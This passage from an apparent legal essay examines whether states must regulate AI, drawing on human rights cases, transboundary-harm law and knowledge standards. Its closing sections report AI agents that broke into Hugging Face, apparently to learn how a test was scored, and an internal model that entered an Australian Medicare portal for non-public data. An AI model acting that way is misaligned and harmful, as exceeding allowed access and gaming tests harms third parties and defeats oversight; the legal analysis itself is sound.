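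| *Cannavacciuolo* (2025) | Authorities aware since at least 1988 | As in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, without proof of the exact effect on each applicant | Diligence in proportion to the danger | A coordinated strategy, monitoring and public information |

### Kalkar and residual risk

German judges had already faced the problem of rare but catastrophic accidents in the 1970s, when a company was building a reactor at Kalkar. It was a fast breeder, which produces more plutonium than it uses. A neighbour challenged its licence, and the Federal Constitutional Court had to decide whether the Atomic Energy Act was constitutional.

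The court upheld the act in 1978. It said that a law guaranteeing absolute safety would demand more than human knowledge can provide and would rule out almost every licence for technology. Citizens have to bear the uncertainty that remains once science and engineering have practically excluded a harm. The court described this residual risk as a burden that everyone in society may be expected to share.

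But the operator first had to take the precautions that were necessary according to the latest science, and if that was technically impossible, the authorities could not grant a licence. The judges also held that parliament had to decide whether to allow nuclear power because the decision was so important, and that it might have to reconsider if new developments undermined its original reasons.

Under *Kalkar*, residual risk is what remains after the required precautions, so a government that has required nothing of AI developers cannot describe all the remaining danger as residual. But the decision is difficult to apply to AI, because nobody has an established method for making a model safe. A strict reading would forbid the most capable models until someone finds one. German judges would probably not go that far without a statute like the Atomic Energy Act, and they leave uncertain forecasts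 largely to parliament. In later cases the Federal Constitutional Court has found a breach of the duty to protect only where the state did nothing or its measures were plainly inadequate.

### Van Duivenboden: damages in South Africa

South Africa's constitution requires the state to "respect, protect, promote and fulfil" the rights it lists. In *Minister of Safety and Security v. Van Duivenboden* (2002), the Supreme Court of Appeal used this provision to decide a claim for damages. A man with a history of drinking and violence had shot his wife and daughter dead and wounded Van Duivenboden, who had come to help. The police had enough information to begin an inquiry into whether the gunman was fit to own firearms but had not done so.

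In Van Duivenboden, the court held that the state does not share a private citizen's usual freedom to stand by while someone else is in danger. Where officials have neglected a constitutional duty, the need to hold the state accountable is a strong reason to allow a claim, particularly if there is no other effective remedy. Van Duivenboden won because an inquiry would probably have led the authorities to take the guns away.

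His claim was easier than one about AI would be, because the police already had the power to hold an inquiry and knew who owned the guns. The judgment would help someone whom a regulator failed to protect even though it had the necessary powers. It does not show that a court would award damages for parliament's failure to create a regulator.

### The American rule

In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that a Wisconsin county had not violated a boy's constitutional rights by failing to protect him from his father, because the Due Process Clause limits what a state may do to people and does not guarantee them protection from each other. County social workers had recorded Joshua DeShaney's injuries and suspected that his father was beating him, but left him at home. In March 1984, when Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain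 damage.

There are two main exceptions. A state must protect people it holds in custody, such as prisoners. Many lower courts also recognise a duty where officials created the danger or made it worse, although the Supreme Court has never clearly adopted that rule.

In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Supreme Court considered whether a statute could change the result. Jessica Gonzales had a restraining order against her husband, and Colorado law said that officers "shall use every reasonable means" to enforce such orders. When he took their three daughters in June 1999, she repeatedly asked the police for help that evening. He killed the girls that night. The Court held that the word "shall" did not remove the police's traditional discretion, and that she had no constitutional entitlement to enforcement.

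In 2011 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, an international body that hears complaints against states in the Americas, found on the same facts that the United States had failed to protect Gonzales and her daughters. The United States does not treat the commission's findings as binding. The commission and the Supreme Court disagreed on whether a government's failure to act can violate a right. The Supreme Court noted in both of its decisions that states remain free to create their own remedies, so Congress or a state legislature could create one for AI.

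### Suits against regulators

An American harmed by a private product may still be able to sue the federal agency that failed to regulate it properly. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows suits for the negligence of federal employees where a private person would be liable in similar circumstances. The Act does not allow suits over discretionary functions, meaning decisions the law leaves to officials' judgment.

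The discretionary function exception defeated a claim against aviation regulators in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984). A fire in the lavatory of a Boeing 707 had killed most of the people on board, and the plaintiffs argued that the regulators had certified the design without checking it properly. The Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs could not sue over the regulators' reliance on spot checks because it was a policy choice about how to use a limited staff.

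Four years later, in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a family's suit against the government to go ahead. Kevan Berkovitz had caught polio as a baby from an oral vaccine that the government had licensed and whose production batch it had approved for release. The Court applied a two-step test. A judge first asks whether a statute, regulation or policy told the official exactly what to do. If so, the official had no discretion and the discretionary function exception does not apply. If the official did have a choice, the exception protects it only if it was based on social, economic or political policy. The family alleged that officials had issued the licence without first receiving the required test data, which no official had discretion to do.

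The exact wording of a law therefore matters. If a statute provides that an agency "may review" AI models, a victim who sued would almost certainly lose. If the statute requires the agency to receive specified test results before approving a model, and an official approves one without them, the victim has a claim like the Berkovitz family's. This gives officials an awkward incentive to prefer vague rules.

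### Human rights law and AI by the end of 2026

No human rights court appears to have ruled on whether a state must regulate general-purpose AI to protect life. The decided cases mostly concern the state's own use of technology. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), for example, the European Court of Human Rights found against Russia for using facial recognition to identify and arrest a peaceful protester. Families who blame a chatbot for a death have generally sued the developer, as when the parents of the American teenager Adam Raine sued OpenAI in 2025.

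The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in 2024. It requires its parties to identify and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, and to consider whether some uses need a ban. But a state can choose how it deals with private companies, need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, and can largely exempt research on systems that are not yet available. The treaty also has no court of its own. Britain signed it in 2024, and in December 2025 a civil society group was still urging the country to speed up ratification (ECNL's *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025)). The UN human rights office takes a firmer line, saying that states must regulate private actors along the whole AI supply chain, including developers (CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI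 lifecycle*).

Britain's most detailed official study is *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament. It concentrates on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. The committee says the law lets developers pass too much liability on to the firms that deploy their models, and it wants an AI bill and a new regulator. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee's proposed prohibitions would extend to the development of very powerful AI.

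The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, however, told the committee that it did not consider the privacy problems "insurmountable under the current legislation". A government could fairly argue that existing laws cover many of the harms in the report. That argument is harder to make about dangerous capabilities, because of the gaps in regulators' powers that the Commons committee listed.

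The government had until 14 November to reply. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says that the deadline passed without any commitments. The prime minister announced guardrails in a speech about two weeks later, but the speech does not bind developers.

### A government that was warned

Suppose the British government's own testing institute reports in January that a new model can break into hospital networks, and ministers do nothing. The developer releases the model in February. In June an attacker uses it to shut down a hospital's systems, and a patient dies. The family sues.

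A British court could not give the family the ruling they most want, that the lack of legislation violated their rights. The Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for public authorities to violate Convention rights, but it expressly excludes a failure to introduce or pass legislation. The family could still sue over failures by ministers or the hospital to use the powers they had. After exhausting their remedies in Britain, they could complain to the European Court of Human Rights about the lack of legislation.

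The patient's relatives would have standing because the patient died. A campaign group that complained before the death would probably fail, because the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear associations in *Cannavacciuolo*. An ordinary citizen would also have trouble. The residents of Campania could point to a map of ninety polluted municipalities, but there is no comparable map of the people most exposed to an AI model. So although a duty of conduct can exist before any disaster, the people it protects may be unable to enforce it until someone has been hurt.

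The government's knowledge of the danger would be the easiest point to prove. The institute's report is much like the experts' report on the rubbish tip because it identifies the danger and reached the responsible officials. A developer's remark about a one in four chance of disaster would be much weaker evidence because it does not identify a danger that anyone could act on. How a warning reached the government would also matter, but a minister could not avoid responsibility simply by leaving the report unread.

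Whether a risk counts as immediate would depend on the kind of danger. In the hospital case, the model worked, the networks were vulnerable and the release date was known, which should satisfy the *KlimaSeniorinnen* test even though nobody could have named the patient in advance. A warning that a model might help someone make a biological weapon would be harder to assess because the evidence is weaker. The possibility that a future system escapes human control would probably fail the test, since experts disagree about whether it will happen. The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that states are already obliged to regulate AI because of the risk of human extinction, but no court has ruled that they are.

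The next issue is the burden on the state. Under *Osman* the police only had to use powers they already possessed, and a minister might say that she had no power to stop the release. That is a good answer to a complaint about operational failures but a poor one to a complaint about the legal framework, because the family is objecting that the state never created the power. The family would therefore do best to rely on *Öneryıldız* and argue that British law did not compel the developer to take any practical safety measures. The government would reply that it had computer-crime laws, security rules for hospitals and voluntary testing, and that the court should respect its choice of means. Voluntary testing would probably be the weakest part of that reply, because the judges in *Öneryıldız* required compulsory rules.

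The government could also argue that it had too little time. Istanbul's authorities had almost two years to act after the experts' report, and Italy had decades, whereas few parliaments could pass a complicated law between January and June. But officials could have warned hospitals and helped them repair their systems within weeks, a cheap precaution like the gas-extraction system at the tip.

Finally, the family must show that action could have had a real prospect of preventing the death or reducing the danger. If the attacker could have downloaded an equally capable open-weight model in June, delaying the release of this one would have achieved little. The comparison with climate change is not much help here, because each tonne of carbon that a country does not emit reduces the harm slightly, whereas an attacker needs only one working model. Repairs to the hospital's systems would have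 helped against any model, so the claim about hospital defences is stronger than the claim about AI legislation. The claim about legislation would be much stronger if the attacker had used a closed model with no equally good substitute.

On the same facts, a German court would ask whether the state's protection was plainly inadequate, and Germany could cite the EU's AI Act in its defense. A South African court would ask whether an official with the power to intervene had negligently failed to do so. In the United States, the family would lose under *DeShaney* because a private attacker caused the death, unless they could show that officials had helped create the danger. They could not sue Congress for failing to pass a law. The Federal Tort Claims Act would not help them either, because federal testing is voluntary, so no official would have broken a specific instruction, as the officials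 in *Berkovitz* allegedly had.

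## Duties between states

The human rights cases mostly concern what a government owes to people on its own territory. If a model built in California helps someone shut down a hospital in Manchester, the patients have little claim against the United States under human rights law. Britain may have a claim, however, because international law also gives states duties to one another. One of the oldest is to prevent people on their territory from doing serious harm in another country.

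States have a duty under customary international law to prevent harm to other states. Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as binding, with or without a treaty. The duty is one of conduct, known as due diligence, which requires a state to take the measures reasonably expected to prevent the harm. Courts worked out what this means in disputes over a smelter, naval mines and a pulp mill, and later applied it to climate change. None of those cases involved software, and lawyers disagree about how far the duty covers AI.

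### A smelter, a minefield and a pulp mill

In the 1920s a private company ran a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about eleven kilometres from the American border. Its sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The farmers had no convenient court to sue in, so the United States took up their complaint with Canada, which paid $350,000 for damage up to 1932. A tribunal awarded another $78,000 for later damage. In its final decision in 1941, the tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause injury by fumes in another, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing". It also set limits on the smelter's emissions that varied with the season and the weather.

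*Trail Smelter* held a government responsible for damage caused by a private firm, so arguments about AI developers usually start with it. But Canada had already agreed by treaty to pay for whatever damage the tribunal found, and the arbitrators did not have to decide whether Canada had been careless. They also found so little international precedent that they relied on US Supreme Court rulings on pollution disputes between American states.

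*Corfu Channel* concerns what a state must know to be responsible for acts committed on its territory. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, held Albania responsible without finding that Albania had laid them. Albania had been watching the channel closely, and experts who visited the coast concluded that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The judges inferred that the government knew about the minelaying, and it had not warned the ships. They held that a state must not knowingly allow anyone to use its territory for acts "contrary to the rights of other States".

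In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held that a state's control of its territory does not by itself prove that it knew of unlawful acts there. But because the injured state cannot search that territory, it may rely more freely on indirect evidence. The same difficulty would arise with AI, since the logs that show what an agent did are usually on the developer's servers.

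In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina challenged Uruguay's authorisation of two mills on the river between them. One of them, built by the Finnish company Botnia, opened in 2007. The ICJ ruled in 2010 that Uruguay had broken a river treaty by authorising the work before informing the two countries' joint commission. The Botnia mill stayed open because Argentina had not shown that it polluted the river unlawfully. The court explained that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them vigilantly and monitor private operators. The state must also assess the risk beforehand when a planned industrial project may do significant harm across a border.

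### The articles of 2001

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law, turned these rulings into a general code in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). The articles apply to lawful activities, so nobody has to show that making the product is wrong. They cover a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm.

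Under the code, a government must require prior authorisation for hazardous activities, based on an assessment of the risk. If the assessment shows a danger to other states, the government must notify them and normally wait up to six months for their reply before it decides. It must then consult them and seek a fair balance of interests. If they object, it may still authorise the activity, but it must take their interests into account. It may withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, though it must cooperate in good faith to share what it can. In an emergency, it must warn the states at risk without delay.

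Some of these duties fit AI badly. A six-month period is longer than the gap between many model releases, and a model offered online could affect almost every country, so a government would struggle to decide whom to notify. The duty to warn of emergencies fits much better, because by the time of an emergency somebody usually knows whose systems are at risk.

The larger difficulty is that the articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. The commission wanted to exclude the damage that one country's monetary or economic policies can do to another. Its commentary gives the example of a stockpile of weapons. The articles cover the risk that the stockpile explodes, because that risk follows from the nature of the material, but not the risk that somebody uses the weapons in a war.

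On that reasoning, a terrorist's use of a model to design a pathogen would probably fall outside the articles. An agent that breaks into a computer on its own initiative is a harder case. The danger comes from the activity itself, as with the exploding stockpile, but it crosses the border as data. If the break-in stops a hospital's ventilators, the injury is physical, and a lawyer could argue that the articles would then apply. The drafters were thinking of reactors and chemical plants and did not settle the point.

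The articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them, according to *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* by Pemmaraju (2023), who was the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on the subject. Fourteen years later, the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) listed no treaty based on them. Courts treat the basic duty of prevention as customary international law, but details such as the six-month wait bind only states that have agreed to them.

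### The climate opinion of July 2025

Climate change is a closer parallel to diffuse risk from AI than the Trail smelter's fumes, because greenhouse gases have millions of sources, while the fumes had one source and one victim state. The General Assembly asked the ICJ what states owe one another over climate change, and the court answered on 23 July 2025. The opinion is advisory and not directly binding, but it carries great authority. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) counts it as only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in nearly eighty years.

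According to the text published by the United Nations, the judges considered the acts and omissions of both states and "non-State actors within their jurisdiction or effective control", including the production as well as the consumption of fossil fuels. Most participants who answered a judge's question about production said that a state's duties extend to licensing and subsidising it. A state that exports coal may therefore bear some responsibility even if others burn it. A government that hosts a developer of open-weight models could face a similar argument, though no court has applied it to software.

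States must regulate private emitters, according to Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States' legal obligations*. A state that fails to do so may be responsible for its own lack of care, but the company's emissions do not become acts of the state. The ICJ also accepted that many small contributions can together create a risk that every contributor has a duty to prevent.

*A landmark climate verdict*, a note by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, says the duty to prevent significant harm is owed to the international community as a whole. A state that has suffered no damage can therefore complain of a breach. According to Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change*, such a state may demand that the breach stop but may not claim reparation for itself. To get reparation, an injured state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the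 breach and its injury, a test the ICJ judges applied flexibly because climate damage is cumulative.

AI lacks two features of the climate case. States had spent more than thirty years making climate treaties, which the court could use to work out what careful conduct looks like. The court could also rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has concluded that humans are unequivocally responsible for warming. The UN has recently set up a forty-member scientific panel on AI, but experts still disagree about the gravest risks.

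### What due diligence consists of

The cases and the articles can be reduced to five elements.

| Element | What a court would ask | For a state with AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Did the state know of the risk, or should it have known? | Test results, incident reports and warnings from other governments |
| Capacity | What could this state reasonably have done? | More from a state whose laws reach the developer than from one that only hosts users |
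| Seriousness of the risk | How likely was the harm, and how bad would it be? | Stricter care over a model that can attack hospitals than over one that gives bad travel advice |
| Regulation of private actors | Did the state make suitable rules, and did it enforce them? | Compulsory risk assessment, monitoring and a power to intervene |
| Notification | Did the state warn and consult those at risk? | Prompt warning of a breach or a stolen model |

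A severe harm can trigger the duty at a lower probability than a minor one, and a rich state with good inspectors will find it harder to claim that it did not know about a risk. A state may also have to notify other states before anyone has proved harm. In 2001 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Ireland and Britain to exchange information about the risks of a British nuclear fuel plant, because "prudence and caution" required it.

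A government can also regulate companies other than developers. *From Compute to Coercion*, a proposal on covert operations that use AI, starts from very similar elements and applies them to companies that rent out computing power. A state could require these companies to identify their customers, keep records, report defined high-risk activity and suspend access in particular cases. The state would still hold the duty under international law, and the companies would have only the obligations set by national law. These rules would help with large training runs and with agents that run in data centres, but they would not cover a small model running on a laptop.

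### The case for a duty to regulate catastrophic AI risk

These elements leave open what a state must do about a disaster that may never happen. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They are law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Their reasoning has five steps:

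1. AI may threaten humanity with extinction, although scientists disagree about whether it does.
2. When harm may be serious or irreversible, lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against it. This is the precautionary principle.
3. The principle is part of general international law, reaches beyond the environment, and can require states to act.
4. The right to life obliges a state to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private firms and threats that remain uncertain.
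5. A state owes this protection to people abroad whom activities on its territory endanger.

One argument based on human rights law is that states must regulate AI development, though it leaves the form of regulation open. The reason for using human rights law is partly practical. A general principle is of little use without a tribunal that can apply it, and several human rights bodies already hear complaints against governments.

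#### An uncertain threat

Druzin and colleagues concede that most experts who give warnings do not claim that extinction is probable. Critics think this defeats the argument. When California debated its 2024 bill, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told legislators that the bill would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats". The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain and its existential risk is not, so regulators should wait until they know more.

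The usual argument for acting before a risk is proven is that the proof may come too late. Vanuatu's ambassador said this on behalf of small island states in 1991, during the first climate negotiations: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Druzin and colleagues also draw on Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005), which is better known for attacking precaution. Sunstein objected that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, even regulation, which has risks of its own. But he made an exception for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability.

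The precautionary principle justifies inexpensive measures against uncertain risks. Its best-known statement, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, refers to "cost-effective measures". Independent testing and incident reports cost little compared with the possible harm, and they also reduce the uncertainty. The case for halting training is much weaker, because a halt would be enormously expensive and nobody can estimate its effect on the risk.

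Druzin and colleagues argue that authorities should not allow AI products on the market until developers fully understand the potential adverse effects, including any existential threat. Developers learn what a model can do largely by testing it, and they never test everything, so this rule would keep most general-purpose models off the market. Druzin and colleagues admit that reversing the burden of proof in this way does not yet have enough international support. The ICJ declined to reverse it in *Pulp Mills*.

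#### The status of precaution

The precautionary principle appears in treaties on the climate, the ozone layer, the sea and biodiversity. Druzin and colleagues also find versions of it in agreements on chemicals and food safety, and EU courts apply it to medicines. Druzin and colleagues infer from these examples that the principle covers dangerous technology in general.

Other authorities are more cautious. In 2006 a panel of the World Trade Organization noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary rule. The law of the sea tribunal's seabed chamber saw only "a trend" in that direction in 2011. Arie Trouwborst, who has written at length in favour of the principle, argued in 2007 that in general international law it was confined to the environment. The ICJ strengthened the principle in its climate opinion, telling states that scientific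 uncertainty does not justify delaying prevention, but that too was an environmental case.

Several of the decisions that Druzin and colleagues cite concern what a government may do rather than what it must do. WTO judges, for example, accepted that a government defending a health measure may rely on a respected minority of scientists. That ruling would help a country defend its AI rules against a trading partner's challenge, but it does not show that a country without such rules has broken the law.

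The best authority offered for an obligation is the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which ruled that due diligence already includes precaution wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". I think this supports a narrower conclusion, that a state owing due diligence cannot excuse itself by saying that the danger is unproven. Precaution affects how a state must perform a duty, but it adds little where it is doubtful that the duty exists.

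#### The right to life, at home and abroad

The UN Human Rights Committee monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty on such rights. In its general comment on the right to life, the committee asks states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats", including those that do not end up killing anyone. A state can also violate the right to life by ignoring a threat that no person caused, such as a coming mudslide. Druzin and colleagues infer that an AI model that had escaped its developer's control would also count as a threat of this kind.

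Some cite *Billy v. Australia* (2022) as support for a duty to prevent future harm from AI. In that case, the UN Human Rights Committee considered what rising seas might do to Torres Strait Islanders in ten to fifteen years. The outcome is less helpful to their argument. The committee found violations of other rights, but most of its members found no violation of the right to life, because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government could make the same argument about a future AI system that might escape control, though the argument would be weaker if the danger could arrive before a law could be passed.

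The argument for the duty is weakest where it extends beyond a state's borders. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in a 2017 opinion on the environment that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people outside its territory if the cause lies inside it. But in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to let young people in Portugal sue other countries over their emissions. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction, and the United States has long insisted that both conditions must be met.

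The countries where the leading developers are based have also not joined all the main human rights treaties. The United States has not ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, and China has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The older duty to prevent cross-border harm is therefore a better basis for claims about such harm than the right to life. It covers harm outside a state's own territory, but the claim belongs to the injured state, not the victim.

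### Whether the duty applies online

The rule in *Corfu Channel* is worded in terms of other states' rights, with no mention of physical harm, so it could cover attacks on computers. Governments have argued for more than a decade about whether it does. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts against other countries' networks, but they listed this as a voluntary norm.

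France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have since said that due diligence binds states online. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish such a rule, and Israel and New Zealand have expressed similar doubts. The United States has not publicly endorsed the rule. States are reluctant partly because a government that had to stop every attack passing through its networks might have to monitor all of its citizens' traffic.

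Even supporters often define the duty narrowly. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of cyber law by independent experts, accepts a duty to stop a serious operation that the state knows about but rejects a general duty to prevent such operations in advance. That is much less than *Pulp Mills* requires of a government licensing a factory.

*Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article from the Partnership on AI (a non-profit whose members include technology companies), says that international law "arguably" requires care from states that allow AI agents to be developed on their territory. It adds that an agent's acts are not directly attributable to a state. Responsibility may be harder to establish for agents because it usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, and agents may do things that nobody foresaw.

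### The agent in the Australian portal

An American firm's agent entered the web portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which raises the question of what the United States had owed Australia.

International law attributes private conduct to a state mainly when the state instructed, directed or controlled it. Voluntary testing by the Commerce Department falls far short of control, so the entry was not an act of the United States. Australia could complain only that the United States had taken too little care.

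Australia would first have to show that the harm was serious enough. If the agent merely looked at pages and left, the damage is probably too slight for *Trail Smelter* or the 2001 articles. If it copied patients' records or interrupted payments, Australia has a much better claim, although there would still be a question under the articles about physical consequences. Under Australia's own published position, a state that is aware of an "internationally wrongful act" coming from its territory, and able to stop it, should take reasonable steps. This does not help Australia much, because a private firm's agent does not ordinarily commit such an act, since the relevant rules bind states.

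Earlier incidents matter because they affect what a government can be expected to know. If no agent had ever left its test environment, the American government would have had no particular reason to expect one in an Australian health portal, and would have owed little until somebody told it. Once told, it should have warned Australia, made sure that the firm stopped the agent, and had the logs preserved. These steps take little effort, and Albania's failure in 1946 was essentially a failure to give a warning.

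After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the United States could no longer say that such conduct was unforeseeable, though it still would not have known about this agent or this portal. Under the *Tallinn Manual*'s approach, the duty begins with knowledge of the particular operation, so the break-in hardly affects whether the United States breached its duty. It matters much more under the approach of *Pulp Mills*, because a known general risk calls for rules, monitoring and an assessment before the next test, and the American arrangements were voluntary. The United States could reply that it was finishing a testing framework and needed time. It could not plead a lack of legal powers, because a state may not rely on gaps in its own law to excuse a breach of international law.

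I think the second approach is better for a known, repeated failure by a handful of firms. The *Tallinn Manual*'s narrower rule is meant to spare governments from having to monitor everybody, a concern that hardly applies to a few developers the government already knows. But this is an argument about what the law should be, and the United States has not accepted the rule it depends on. Australia could not easily take the question to court either, because the United States withdrew its general consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s. In practice, Australia can protest, ask for the logs and press for new commitments.

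### New duties under negotiation

Because existing law is uncertain, some governments want to agree on explicit duties. The two most developed efforts are a US-China dialogue and a British proposal to the G20.

President Trump and President Xi Jinping announced an AI dialogue in September 2026. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the Chinese State Council calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a direct line for serious incidents and said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September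 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. This is the US account. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi asked in broader terms for AI to remain under human control. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

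The incident channel would give the two countries something close to the duty of notification in the 2001 articles. The announcements do not define an incident or say whether a government must report one that its own company caused. Because the channel would run only between Washington and Beijing, it would not alert other countries, such as Australia.

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would include Australia, a G20 member. Prime Minister Burnham told the UN in September that he would seek "a single set of global principles and standards" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). By 30 November Britain had named the plan and set out the four guardrails. 10 Downing Street says that Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit and offer its expertise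 to other countries. IBTimes UK reports that the compact is due to be agreed at the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. For now it is a British proposal that binds no one, as the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan stresses in *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

The G20 compact would probably not be a treaty, because G20 leaders normally issue political declarations, which no court enforces. It could still have legal effects, because the International Law Commission expected the standard of reasonable care to change over time, and judges look to international standards when they decide what a careful state would have done. If the G20 adopted a rule that governments report serious incidents to the countries affected, a member that later failed to report one would have difficulty claiming it had taken reasonable care.

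## What a government must know and find out

Duties to protect people usually depend on what the authorities knew or ought to have known. Officials cannot warn another country about an incident they have never heard of, and few people would blame them for missing a danger that nobody could have discovered. This standard is awkward to apply to AI because a company's own staff are normally the first to learn what its models have done, and the law often lets the company decide whether to tell anyone.

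### Actual and constructive knowledge

An authority has actual knowledge of a danger once the information has reached it, as happened when the experts' report on the Ümraniye rubbish tip reached four Istanbul councils in 1991. It has constructive knowledge of a danger that a reasonably careful authority in the same position would have known about. Courts often treat the two alike, as the European Court of Human Rights did in *Osman*.

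The "ought to have known" standard is easy to apply when an authority could have obtained the information. An inspector who had the right to enter a factory and never went ought to have known what a visit would have shown her. The standard is much harder to apply when the authority had no inspectors, no right of entry and no system for receiving reports. Saying that it ought to have known then means that someone ought to have given it the means to find out, which requires a budget and usually a statute. Any fault lies more with ministers and parliament than with the official.

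In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes because he has not read the medical journal that described the danger. He acts on his best understanding, so any moral blame has to come from his earlier failure to read. People disagree about how much blame such a failure justifies. Governments are easier to judge than the doctor because keeping informed about dangers to the public is a large part of their job.

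Courts have gone some way towards requiring states to find out about risks. In *Öneryıldız* the European Court of Human Rights required states to have procedures for discovering faults in dangerous activities, and in *Cannavacciuolo* it held that Italy should have established how dangerous the waste was. English judges expect something similar of employers. In *Stokes v. Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), a factory worker had died of a cancer caused by oil, and the company's medical officer had known of the risk but had not arranged warnings or regular examinations. The judge held that employers must keep reasonably up to date with new knowledge about a hazard, and that an employer who knows more than most may have to take more precautions.

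In all these cases somebody already suspected a problem. No government can investigate everything, and it needs some information to decide where to look. A workable duty to inquire is therefore stronger when the government has received more warnings or the potential harm is greater, and weaker when inquiry is more expensive. Asking half a dozen developers what their agents have been doing costs very little, but finding out what thousands of people are doing with an open-weight model on their own computers would be very expensive and involve extensive surveillance.

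### From Hugging Face to Medicare

The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July 2026. The company disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, the non-profit that investigated, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in the test had joined in, and judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. For several days, then, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it, and OpenAI, which had the records, had not made the connection.

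OpenAI then searched its records of earlier tests and training and found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website in June. This Medicare incident happened more than three weeks before the one at Hugging Face but came to light after it.

#### 18 June: the entry

OpenAI staff assigned an internal model to research spending on medicines. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, the model tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it then entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. The portal supplies aggregate figures to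 researchers, and neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

The government did not know about the entry, but it had reason to worry about its older systems. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the portal as a dated legacy system. In 2024 the national audit office, ANAO, found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). ANAO records that the agency agreed to ten recommendations. By May 2026 the government was telling its agencies, in the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, that frontier AI increased the danger from known flaws and old systems. The audit did not examine this portal, and a careful agency might still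 have missed the break-in. But the government owned the server and could test, monitor or retire it without anyone's permission.

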